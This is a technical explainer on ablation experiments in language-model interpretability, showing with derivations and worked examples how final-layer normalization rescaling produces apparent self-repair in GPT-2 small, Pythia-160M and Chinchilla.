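# LayerNorm rescaling as a source of apparent self-repair in ablation experiments

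## What an ablation measures, and what self-repair means

Ablation is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained neural network by what its internal parts compute. The experimenter removes one part of the network, or overwrites its output, then runs the network again to see how the result changes. In large language models, the result often gets worse by much less than the part contributed, although one would expect it to get worse by at least that much. Researchers call this shortfall self-repair, and they have mostly explained it by other parts of the network changing their behavior after the ablation. The shortfall can also arise without any other part changing, because the model divides its internal state by a measure of that state's size just before it produces its output, and removing a part changes that size.

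### The residual stream, the final normalization and the logits

Transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at each position. For every position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

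Because heads and MLP layers only ever add to the residual stream, its final value is a plain sum:

$$r = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n$$

Each $C_i$ is the output of one component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use "component" for anything that adds an output to the stream: a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer. They also count the initial encoding.

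The model does not read its prediction off $r$ directly. It normalizes $r$ first. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation that GPT-2 uses, as a way to make training faster and more stable. For a vector with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(r)_j = g_j\,\frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma} + b_j, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (r_j-\mu)^2}$$

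where the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean does little useful work, and dropped it along with its cost in computing time. Their RMSNorm is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r)_j = g_j\,\frac{r_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(r)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j r_j^2}$$

When the entries of $r$ average to zero, the two divisors are equal. Meta's Llama models use RMSNorm.

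The two can mostly be treated as the same operation when studying self-repair. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are both linear steps, so an analyst can fold them into the weight matrices on either side. (*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, a 2026 paper, shows when a model can drop the centering without changing its predictions.) The remaining step is division by a single number, the normalization scale $S$, which is $\sigma$ in LayerNorm and $\mathrm{RMS}(r)$ in RMSNorm. $S$ is proportional to the length of the residual stream, measured after centering in the case of LayerNorm. If every entry of $r$ doubles, $S$ doubles too and the output stays the same, an invariance that Ba and colleagues derived for LayerNorm and Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm. The prediction therefore depends on the direction of the final residual stream but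 not on its length.

Transformers also normalize the stream on its way into each attention and MLP layer. A final normalization comes just before the unembedding, the last matrix, which turns the normalized vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Softmax has a property that affects how one should measure changes. If all logits rise by the same constant, the probabilities do not move. An ablation that shifted every logit down by 0.3 would therefore have done nothing to the prediction, though a naive reading of the correct token's logit would show a loss. Rushing and Nanda guard against this by centering the logits: at each position they subtract the average over the vocabulary, so that only movement relative to the other tokens is left. (This has nothing to do with the centering inside LayerNorm.)

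Another safeguard is to compare the logits of two tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to study GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, so any constant added to both cancels. Across 100,000 such prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time.

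Both safeguards remove any constant that the ablation adds to every logit, but they don't correct for a changed normalization scale, which multiplies every logit by a common factor.

### Kinds of ablation, and two measures of effect

Ablating a component means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. This is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found it noisy. They suggested that later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a fixed offset, which zeroing also destroys. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, and so removes only what varies from text to text. Their reference texts had the same grammar as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names, so the average carried no information about which name was correct.

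Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on an unrelated input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called it probably the most principled choice, since the model really produces every inserted vector, whereas zeros are usually unlike anything the rest of the model received in training. The result is noisy because it depends on which other input is drawn, so they drew 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the component's outputs first and runs the model once. Different replacements can also leave residual streams with different norms, so two experiments that ablate the same head in different ways may find different amounts of rescaling.

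Once the replacement is in, one can let the rest of the model run on and record the whole change in the output. That is the total effect:

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{ablated}} - \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

It covers everything the component did, including the information it passed to later heads and MLP layers.

The direct effect is narrower. Take the clean run, hold $S$ at its value there, and the logit of the correct token becomes a sum with one term per component (plus a constant from the bias). The term for component $i$ is its direct effect,

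$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{C_i\cdot u}{S}$$

where $u$ is the unembedding direction of the correct token, with the gain folded in. A head whose output points along $u$ raises the logit by itself. A head whose output is useful only as material for later layers may have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect.

Holding $S$ at its value is a convention that not every study follows. Rushing and Nanda measured all direct effects at the clean scale. Wang and colleagues used path patching: they replaced one head's output, froze all the other heads at their clean outputs, and recomputed the MLP layers and the normalizations. Their direct effect therefore includes any change in the final scale, along with whatever passes through the MLP layers, so it contains some of the rescaling that is counted as self-repair under the clean-scale convention.

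### Self-repair as a subtraction

If nothing else in the model depended on a component, and the scale stayed put, then ablating the component should change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the departure from that prediction:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Replacing its output with an unrelated one leaves a direct effect of about zero, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that something compensated for 0.3 of the 0.5 that the head had supplied.

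The meaning of a negative self-repair value depends on the sign of the head's direct effect. If a head pushes the correct token's logit down, ablating it should raise the logit. Self-repair makes the logit rise by less than expected, so the value is negative. If the head's direct effect is positive, a negative value means the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution, because later components depended on the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair.

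Because the quantity is what remains after a subtraction, it doesn't show what caused it. A later head may have increased its contribution, or an MLP layer that used to cancel part of the ablated head's output may have stopped because there was nothing left to cancel. Changes like these make up the downstream response. Alternatively, every later component may have produced exactly the same output as before, while the final normalization divided the sum by a smaller $S$, which is the rescaling term. The 0.3 includes all of these effects.

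They can be separated in the last layer of a parallel-attention model. In a sequential transformer such as GPT-2, a layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before its MLP layer reads it, so the MLP layer can still react when a head in the last layer is ablated. In a parallel-attention model, such as the openly available Pythia models, which come in several sizes, the heads and the MLP layer both read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer, and the model adds their outputs together afterwards. No head or MLP layer therefore comes after an ablated head in the last layer, and only the final normalization lies between that head and the logits.

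### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair first came up as an obstacle when Wang and colleagues were trying to identify every attention head that GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task. They had found three "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. To check that they had missed no others, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

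When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that heads that had contributed slightly before the ablation were now the main contributors. They named eight of these heads "backup name movers". Of the two "negative name movers", which normally lower the correct name's logit, one now lowered it less and the other raised it. A changed divisor multiplies all contributions by the same positive number, so normalization alone poorly explains why a head would change sign or why different heads would now contribute most. It could still have supplied part of the compensation. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the normalizations, and they listed the effect of "MLPs and layer norms" among the things they did not understand. They guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so might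 encourage redundancy.

The name "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda note that, on ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind then looked for the same behavior in a larger model and a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, with RMSNorm, and tested factual recall on 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset (a typical one asks for the sport that Honus Wagner played). They ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads, and tracked the centered logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. In their illustrative cases, ablating one attention layer made a slightly later one contribute more. For example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.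 Late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

When McGrath and colleagues read off a layer's contribution, they fix the normalization scale "to the value attained in the forward pass". For the clean run, this can only mean the clean scale. But an ablated run has its own forward pass and its own scale, so for that run the phrase could mean either one. They probably used the clean scale throughout, because they describe layers before the ablated one as having exactly the same contribution in both runs, which is true only if both runs use the same divisor.

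On that reading, the 70 percent measures only the downstream response. Its formula adds up the changes in direct effect of the later attention and MLP layers (including the MLP that follows the ablated attention in the same layer) and has no term for the normalization. The total effect, however, comes from the full ablated run, in which the model divides by the new scale. McGrath and colleagues attribute the mismatch between their direct and total measures to later layers changing their outputs, but some of it could equally have come from the changed divisor, which their accounting could not have shown.

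The cause of self-repair is still in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call the mechanism unclear and then propose their own. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures repair as the gap between the model's actual output and a baseline in which nothing responds to the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats the normalization as a separate channel, because an ablation changes its statistics and can rescale everything that remains. If the logit falls by 0.2 instead of the expected 0.5, some of the 0.3 difference may come from later components responding and some from the normalization dividing by a different number.

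## How a smaller residual stream raises every other contribution

The rescaling term is easiest to derive for an attention head in the last layer of a parallel-attention model, where only the final normalization comes after the head. Ablating the head changes the final residual stream from $r$ to $r + \Delta C$, where $\Delta C$ is the head's new output minus its old output. Every other term in the residual stream sum stays the same.

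### The change in the logit, step by step

Rushing and Nanda derive the result in a few lines. On the clean run, the logit of the correct token is

$$\mathrm{logit} = \frac{r\cdot u}{S}$$

(LayerNorm also adds a constant, which comes in below.) On the ablated run, both the stream and the scale are different:

$$\mathrm{logit}' = \frac{r\cdot u + \Delta C\cdot u}{S'}$$

Direct effects use the clean scale, so the next step is to multiply and divide by $S$:

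$$\mathrm{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot u}{S} + \frac{\Delta C\cdot u}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

Subtracting the clean logit gives

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the scale does not change, $S/S'$ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$. If the scale shrinks, the normalization amplifies both the existing logit and the loss of the head's contribution. The gain on the existing logit is usually larger, because one head contributes only a small part of it.

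Subtracting $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ from both sides leaves the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

The expression $\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the logit that the ablated model would produce at the clean scale. Rescaling adds a percentage of this logit, and even a small percentage can matter. Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect significant in many models once it exceeds 1, and it rarely reaches 4, while the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more. A scale ratio of 1.02 increases a gap of 10 by 0.2.

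*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that after LayerNorm centers and divides a vector, the result always has length $\sqrt{d}$. The components' scaled contributions must add up to a vector of that length, so if removing one component makes the centered residual stream shorter, LayerNorm scales up the contributions of the others.

The derivation assumes only that the logit is a linear function of the normalized stream, so the same formula holds for a centered logit or the difference between two logits, as long as every term is computed for the same quantity.

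LayerNorm adds its bias after dividing by the scale, so a change of scale doesn't affect the bias. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) lists this addition as the last step of the operation. An exact calculation would subtract the bias's contribution from "logit" before multiplying by $S/S' - 1$, which Rushing and Nanda's formula doesn't do. RMSNorm has no bias, so the formula needs no correction for Llama models.

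### A worked example

Suppose the clean scale is 10, the correct token has a logit of 12, and its closest competitor has a logit of 6, with no contribution from the bias. A last-layer head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token and 0 on the competitor. Zero ablation removes the 0.5 and lowers the scale to 9.8, so the scale ratio is 10/9.8, or about 1.0204.

| | Clean run, scale 10 | Without the head, scale 10 | Without the head, scale 9.8 |
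|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 12 | 11.5 | 11.735 |
| Competitor | 6 | 6 | 6.122 |
| Logit difference | 6 | 5.5 | 5.612 |

The head contributed 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.265. The missing 0.235 looks like repair of 47 percent of the direct effect. The competitor's logit rises by 0.122, even though the head contributed nothing to it, so the logit difference falls by 0.388. Measured by logit difference, the apparent repair is only 0.112, or 22 percent of the direct effect.

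The two percentages differ for the same ablation because the rescaling term is proportional to the measured quantity, and the correct token's logit is twice the logit difference. Centering the logits also affects the rescaling term because it sets the zero point. If the correct token's centered logit is negative, as it can be when the model predicts badly, a smaller residual stream makes it more negative.

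The correct token's logit would not fall if the scale shrank by the same proportion as the sum it divides. Losing 0.5 out of 12 is a drop of 4.2 percent, so the break-even scale is about 9.58. At any smaller scale, ablating a helpful head raises the logit of the token it was helping. This is plausible, since Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M reduces the stream's norm by around 5 percent. For the logit difference, the break-even scale is lower, about 9.17.

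For a weaker head, a smaller drop in scale is enough to offset the lost direct effect. If the head's direct effect were 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the scale still fell to 9.8, the rescaling term would be 0.244, almost five times the direct effect, and the logit would rise by 0.194. The rescaling term depends mainly on the size of the logit and the change of scale, so dividing it by a tiny direct effect gives a huge percentage that carries little information about the head.

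### When an ablation shortens the stream

Everything so far assumes that the ablation makes the scale smaller. Whether it does depends on the direction of the head's output relative to the rest of the stream. Call the head's output $C$ and everything else $R$, so that $r = R + C$. (For LayerNorm, take all of these vectors after centering.) Then

$$\|r\|^2 = \|R\|^2 + 2\,R\cdot C + \|C\|^2$$

Zero ablation removes the head's output $C$ and leaves the rest of the stream, $R$, so the squared norm falls by $2\,R\cdot C + \|C\|^2$. Removing an output at right angles to $R$ therefore still shortens the stream. The stream gets longer only if $C$ points against $R$ strongly enough that $2\,R\cdot C < -\|C\|^2$. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) says that ablating a component generally amplifies the remaining ones. That is usually right,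 but a head that mostly cancels other components can be an exception.

Alignment has a large influence because $R$ is long. In the worked example, with lengths in the same units as $S$, an output at right angles to the rest would need a length of about 2, a fifth of the whole stream, to account for the drop from 10 to 9.8. An output of length 1 does the same if its cosine similarity with the rest is 0.15. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

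Rushing and Nanda suggest alignment between components as a possible reason the scale tends to fall. They argue that components are often correlated, particularly on tokens where the head has a high direct effect, because other components are then probably predicting the same token.

Some independent evidence for this comes from larger models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten math problems and compared the output of each attention and MLP layer with the residual stream before that output was added. The cosine similarity was mostly positive in the early layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half of the network. It turned positive again around the middle, which they interpret as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. The outputs in the second half also had smaller norms relative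 to the stream, except in the last few layers, where they grew again. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for most of its pretrained models, with updates nearly orthogonal to the stream in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it in later layers.

On this evidence, removing a component from the last few layers should shorten the stream most, because outputs there are long and aligned with the stream. But neither result shows whether removing a particular head would shorten it. Csordás and colleagues measured whole layers and compared them with the stream at that depth rather than the final stream. A head can point against the stream even when its layer's total output is aligned with it.

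Mean and resample ablation put another output, $\tilde C$, in place of $C$. The squared norm becomes

$$\|R+\tilde C\|^2 = \|R\|^2 + 2\,R\cdot\tilde C + \|\tilde C\|^2$$

An output from an unrelated text probably doesn't align with $R$, but it still has length. The head in the worked example has an output of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.15. Replacing that output with one of the same length at right angles to the rest gives a scale of 9.85 instead of 9.8. If the original output was also at right angles to the rest, such a replacement leaves the scale at 10, so there is no rescaling.

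Resampling also tends to leave a longer stream than mean ablation does. Let $\bar C$ be the average of the outputs that resampling draws from. Averaged over many draws,

$$\mathrm{E}\,\|R+\tilde C\|^2 = \|R+\bar C\|^2 + \mathrm{E}\,\|\tilde C-\bar C\|^2$$

The last term is the variance of the head's output, which mean ablation averages away. So zero ablation usually leaves the shortest stream, mean ablation a somewhat longer one, and resample ablation the longest. This order can change, since zero ablation leaves the shortest stream only if the replacement doesn't point against $R$. Rushing and Nanda saw the usual order in a Pythia-160M head, but for a last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

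A replacement can also point in the opposite direction from the original output. Ahmad and colleagues consider this case because their interventions don't delete anything. They replace a neuron's activation with the value it has for a statement of the opposite truth value, and then overshoot that value. Suppose an intervention subtracts $t$ times the head's output, so that $t=1$ is zero ablation and $t=2$ reverses the output's sign:

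$$\|r-tC\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2t\,r\cdot C + t^2\|C\|^2$$

If the output aligns with the stream, a small $t$ shortens the stream, but a large $t$ lengthens it because the squared term outweighs the linear one. In the worked example, reversing the aligned output of length 1 would shorten the stream to about 9.70, which is further than zero ablation would. The stream returns to its original length only when $t$ reaches about 5. Deletions normally shorten the stream, so Ahmad and colleagues say they would keep a frozen-scale control for them.

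The geometry also raises a question about the word "repair". For an output much shorter than the stream, the scale ratio after zero ablation is approximately $1 + r\cdot C/\|r\|^2$. Putting this into the formula for the logit and dropping the smallest terms gives

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} \approx -\frac{1}{S}\left(C - \frac{r\cdot C}{\|r\|^2}\,r\right)\cdot u$$

The vector in brackets is the head's output minus the part that points along the final stream. That part lengthens the stream without changing its direction, so the normalization divides it out and it has no effect on the prediction. The direct effect at the clean scale still counts it as a contribution. Seen this way, the apparent self-repair comes from how the direct effect is measured, and the ablation has not triggered any compensation. The approximation is rough for an output as long as the one in the worked example, where it gives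 a rescaling term of 0.30 instead of the exact 0.235.

### Confidence changes, the ranking does not

The scale ratio is the same for every token in the vocabulary. For any token $t$,

$$\mathrm{logit}'_t = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\mathrm{logit}_t + \Delta\mathrm{DE}_t)$$

Multiplying all the logits by one positive number cannot change their order. If the correct token would still be ahead without the head at the clean scale, it stays ahead. If it would have fallen behind, it stays behind, however small $S'$ is. (The LayerNorm bias makes this slightly inexact, since each token gets its own unscaled constant and two nearly tied tokens could swap places.)

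The correct token's logit can partly recover even when rescaling does not restore the correct prediction. Suppose the correct token had started at 6.3 and the competitor at 6, with the same head and the same two scales. Without the head, the logits are 5.8 and 6 at the clean scale, and 5.918 and 6.122 after rescaling. The correct token's logit has recovered 0.118 of the lost 0.5, or 24 percent. But removing the head has put the wrong token first, and rescaling slightly increases that token's lead, from 0.2 to 0.204.

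Rescaling affects confidence in the same way as lowering the temperature, which makes a model's sampling less random. In the original worked example, the clean model favors the correct token over the competitor by about 403 to 1. Removing the head while keeping the clean scale lowers the odds to 245 to 1, and using the smaller scale raises them to 274 to 1.

A slight amplification raises a token's probability only if its logit is above the average logit weighted by the model's own probabilities. The token's centered logit rises whenever its logit is above the plain average over the vocabulary, which counts implausible tokens as much as plausible ones. A token whose logit lies between these two averages therefore gains centered logit but loses probability. Researchers who report only the correct token's logit can count this as self-repair.

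### Isolating the rescaling term when later components respond

For most heads, later heads and MLP layers also change their outputs after an ablation. Let $Q$ be the sum of the changes in their direct effects, read at the clean scale. The same steps as before now give

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\Delta\mathrm{DE}+Q)$$

and therefore

$$\text{self-repair} = Q + \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(\mathrm{logit}+\Delta\mathrm{DE}+Q)$$

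Here $Q$ is the downstream response and the rest is the rescaling term. Later components now also affect the rescaling term, because their changed outputs are added to the residual stream, whose size determines $S'$.

One way to isolate the effect of the normalization is to freeze all later components at their clean outputs and let only the final scale move. The experimenter compares this run with one that freezes the scale too. Rushing and Nanda introduce the effect this way, reporting that letting the scale move recovers a significant part of the logit. Writing $S'_0$ for the scale when only the ablated head's output has changed, the comparison measures

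$$\left(\frac{S}{S'_0}-1\right)(\mathrm{logit}+\Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used, already includes the effect of this rescaling in the direct effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses path patching because the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a component's output, ignores the normalization. The direct effects of two components may not sum to the effect of removing both, because removing them together changes the scale differently from removing each alone. In that study, however, patching ten neurons of one MLP layer together gave the same result as summing their individual effects.

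Scale freezing still lets later components respond to the ablation. The experimenter runs the ablated model as usual up to the final normalization, then divides by $S$ instead of $S'$. Only the unembedding comes after that point, so the freeze cannot alter what any component does. The logit in this run changes by $\Delta\mathrm{DE}+Q$, and the difference between this logit and the one from the ordinary ablated run is the rescaling term. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations to keep the model closer to its normal operation. This algebra holds only if the freeze is limited to the final normalization, because freezing the normalizations inside the network, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, also changes what later components read.

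*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* applies the same idea to gradient methods, which estimate the effects of many ablations without running each one. An ordinary gradient includes how the LayerNorm scale responds, so it can underestimate a component's contribution. The paper's "Layernorm Freeze" treats the scale as a constant when computing the gradient.

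One can also calculate the term without an additional run by reading every component's direct effect at the clean scale in both the clean and the ablated run, adding up the changes, and subtracting the total from $\Delta\mathrm{logit}$. This works because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the logits are linear in the layer outputs as long as the scale is constant. Rushing and Nanda use this remainder when they divide self-repair between attention heads, MLP layers and LayerNorm, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* uses it for its final-normalization term. The remainder should equal the result of scale freezing, since both methods compare the full change in the logit with $\Delta\mathrm{DE}+Q$, but in practice it also includes anything missing from the sum, such as a component that the analyst forgot to count.

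Freezing the later components can give a different answer. The worked example shows this if we add an MLP layer after the head. When the head is removed, this layer adds 0.2 to the correct token's logit at the clean scale. Its changed output also lengthens the stream, so the final scale is 9.9 instead of 9.8. The logit would be 11.7 at the clean scale, and dividing by 9.9 instead of 10 raises it to 11.818. The logit therefore falls by 0.182 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.318.

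Scale freezing and the remainder method both assign 0.2 of this to the MLP layer and 0.118 to rescaling, which makes rescaling 37 percent of the self-repair. With the MLP layer frozen, the scale would have been 9.8 and the rescaling term 0.235, or 74 percent of the same self-repair. In general, the rescaling term from scale freezing minus the one from freezing the later components is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-\frac{S}{S'_0}\right)(\mathrm{logit}+\Delta\mathrm{DE}) + \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)Q$$

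The part with $\mathrm{logit}+\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ arises because the later components change the scale, and the part with $Q$ arises because the scale multiplies their responses. In the example, these parts are −0.119 and +0.002, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the MLP layer's effect on the scale. If the layer's output had shortened the stream instead, the disagreement would have had the opposite sign.

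In the last layer of a parallel-attention model, $Q$ is zero and $S'_0$ equals $S'$, so all the methods agree. Elsewhere, freezing the later components measures the effect normalization would have if nothing else reacted, while scale freezing and the remainder method measure its effect in the actual run. The latter two methods also count some active responses as rescaling. If a later component reacts to the ablation by changing only the length of the stream, and adds nothing in the direction of the correct token, its $Q$ is zero and its entire effect appears in the rescaling term.

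## Last-layer heads in Pythia-160M, where only the normalization can respond

Pythia-160M is one of eight language models in the Pythia suite, which the nonprofit lab EleutherAI released for research. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) lists it with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 entries. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads, but Pythia-160M uses parallel attention, which makes training more efficient without harming performance, according to *Pythia* (2023). Parallel attention also means that no later component can respond when an experimenter ablates a last-layer head, so any self-repair must come from the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda used this to observe rescaling without freezing anything.

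### How often the scale falls

Their main example is L11H2, which is head 2 in layer 11, the last of the 12 layers (numbered from zero). They ablated it across 1 million tokens of The Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. They then kept the 2 percent of tokens on which the head had its highest direct effect, about 20,000 tokens, and calculated the scale ratio $S/S'$ for each under three kinds of ablation.

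| Replacement for the output of L11H2 | Selected tokens with a scale ratio above 1 | Other selected tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Output on an unrelated text (resample) | 90.66% | 1,870 |
| Average output (mean) | 98.75% | 250 |
| Zeros | 100% | 0 |

The geometry predicts this order. Deleting the head's output shortened the stream on every selected token, so the output never pointed against the other components strongly enough to reverse the effect. Resample ablation inserts a real output, which is sometimes long enough, or well enough aligned with the stream, to leave the stream longer than before. Rushing and Nanda describe drawing one replacement text, whereas McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15, so chance probably accounts for some of the exceptions.

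These percentages count every token where the scale fell, so a ratio of 1.001 counts as much as one of 1.05. The histogram's axis runs from 0.96 to 1.06, so most changes are a few percent or less.

As Rushing and Nanda argue, changes this small can still matter. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 logits to a 10-logit gap, and 0.2 is a fifth of the direct effect they often treat as significant. An analyst who measures a head's importance by the change in logits would therefore make a noticeable error.

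A gap of 10 is large, however. For the average gap of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on the IOI task, the same ratio adds only 0.07. Even at a gap of 10, the model's prediction hardly changes, because the extra 0.2 only raises the odds in favor of the leading token from about 22,000:1 to about 27,000:1. Rescaling changes the logits most where the model is already nearly certain.

Removing some heads changes the scale by more than 2 percent. For another last-layer head, L11H0, Rushing and Nanda plot the ratio of the ablated stream's length to the clean stream's length, which is the inverse of the scale ratio. They report that removing such a head can shorten the stream by around 5 percent, and that zero ablation changes the length most. Shortening the stream by 5 percent gives a scale ratio of about 1.053, which would widen a 10-logit gap by 0.53.

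They do not find this surprising, because earlier work found that the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer, so late heads should contribute a lot of it. But in some EleutherAI models, the length falls over part of the network.

### When removing a helpful head raises the logit

Rushing and Nanda also plotted the direct effect of L11H0 on individual tokens against the change in the correct token's logit after each kind of ablation. (They call the head L11H10 in the text, but L11H0 in the figure's caption and in the plot of stream lengths. The axis label "logit difference" here means the ablated logit minus the clean one, not a comparison of two tokens.) Without self-repair, removing a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by 1, so every token would lie on the line $y=-x$. Under zero ablation, some tokens with a positive direct effect lie above zero, which means that deleting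 the head raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising it too.

These tokens are past the break-even point from the earlier worked example because deleting the head shrank the scale by a larger proportion than it shrank the logit before rescaling. If the correct token has a centered logit of 12 and the scale falls by 5 percent, the logit rises whenever the head's direct effect is below 0.6.

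If a head lowers the correct token's logit by 0.5, deleting it should raise the logit by 0.5. Compensation by another component would make this rise smaller, but rescaling makes it larger. With the same logit and scale as before, the logit rises from 12 to 12.5 if the scale is held at its clean value, and to 13.16 if the scale is allowed to change. Rescaling raises a positive logit whether the head had been raising or lowering it, so it looks like repair only on tokens where the head had been raising the logit.

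Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but they now regard this part of self-repair as a side effect of how ablations change the stream's length. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, because it changes that length most. This helps only partly, since resample ablation still reduced the scale on nine out of ten selected tokens for L11H2.

Their plots for mean and resample ablation are also harder to interpret than the one for zero ablation. The horizontal axis is the head's original direct effect, which they use to approximate the change in direct effect because the replacement output usually has a direct effect near zero. When it doesn't, a token can lie off the $y=-x$ line without any self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its replacement adds 0.2, the logit falls by 0.3 at an unchanged scale. On the plot, this looks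 like a repair of 0.2, although nothing has compensated for the ablation. Calculating self-repair from the actual change in direct effect avoids this problem.

### Two heads in GPT-2 small

Rushing and Nanda repeated the scale measurement on two last-layer heads of GPT-2 small, again keeping the tokens with the highest direct effect. For L11H3, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two ablations did, but for the second head all three changed it by similar amounts. The caption calls the second head L11H10 and the text calls it L11H11, so it is unclear which head they measured.

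They don't explain the contrast, but it may come from the geometry. Some heads write much the same vector on every text. Mean ablation keeps this constant part, and resample ablation restores most of it through the replacement output, but zero ablation deletes it. If the constant part is long and points in the same direction as the residual stream, zero ablation will shorten the stream much more than the other two ablations do. L11H3 may be a head of this kind. A head that writes very little on most texts and a lot on a few would behave like the second head. Its average output and its output on a random text are both close to zero, so the three ablations have almost the same effect.

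GPT-2 small also doesn't isolate the effect of normalization as Pythia-160M does, because its last MLP layer can respond to the ablation and change the length of the residual stream. The measured scale therefore reflects both the missing head and the MLP layer's response. The comparison shows that the choice of ablation matters more for some heads than for others, but it doesn't measure how much of their self-repair comes from rescaling.

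### What the choice of tokens and heads does to the result

Rushing and Nanda had a good reason to keep only 2 percent of the tokens. A head has a significant direct effect on few tokens, and including the rest would mostly add noise because there is little to repair on them. But the selection also increases the scale ratio, as they acknowledge, because other components are probably predicting the same token as the head on the selected tokens.

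The selection can raise the ratio even without such agreement. If a head's output were always at right angles to the rest of the stream, resample ablation would lengthen the stream about as often as it shortened it over all tokens, since the original and the replacement come from the same range of outputs. But a high direct effect usually requires a long output, so on the selected tokens the original would tend to be longer than a replacement from an ordinary token, and ablation would lower the scale on most of them. The direct effect is also divided by the clean scale, so the selection favors tokens with a short clean stream, where a head's output makes up a larger part of the stream.

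The 90.66 percent therefore applies to tokens on which L11H2 was unusually active, and doesn't confirm that components tend to align. The 100 percent under zero ablation doesn't confirm it either, because deleting an output at right angles to the rest of the stream always shortens the stream. The 5 percent fall for L11H0 is better evidence of alignment. An output at right angles to the rest would have to be about 31 percent as long as the whole clean stream for its deletion to cause that fall, which is a lot for one of 144 heads. An output that points partly along the stream could be much shorter.

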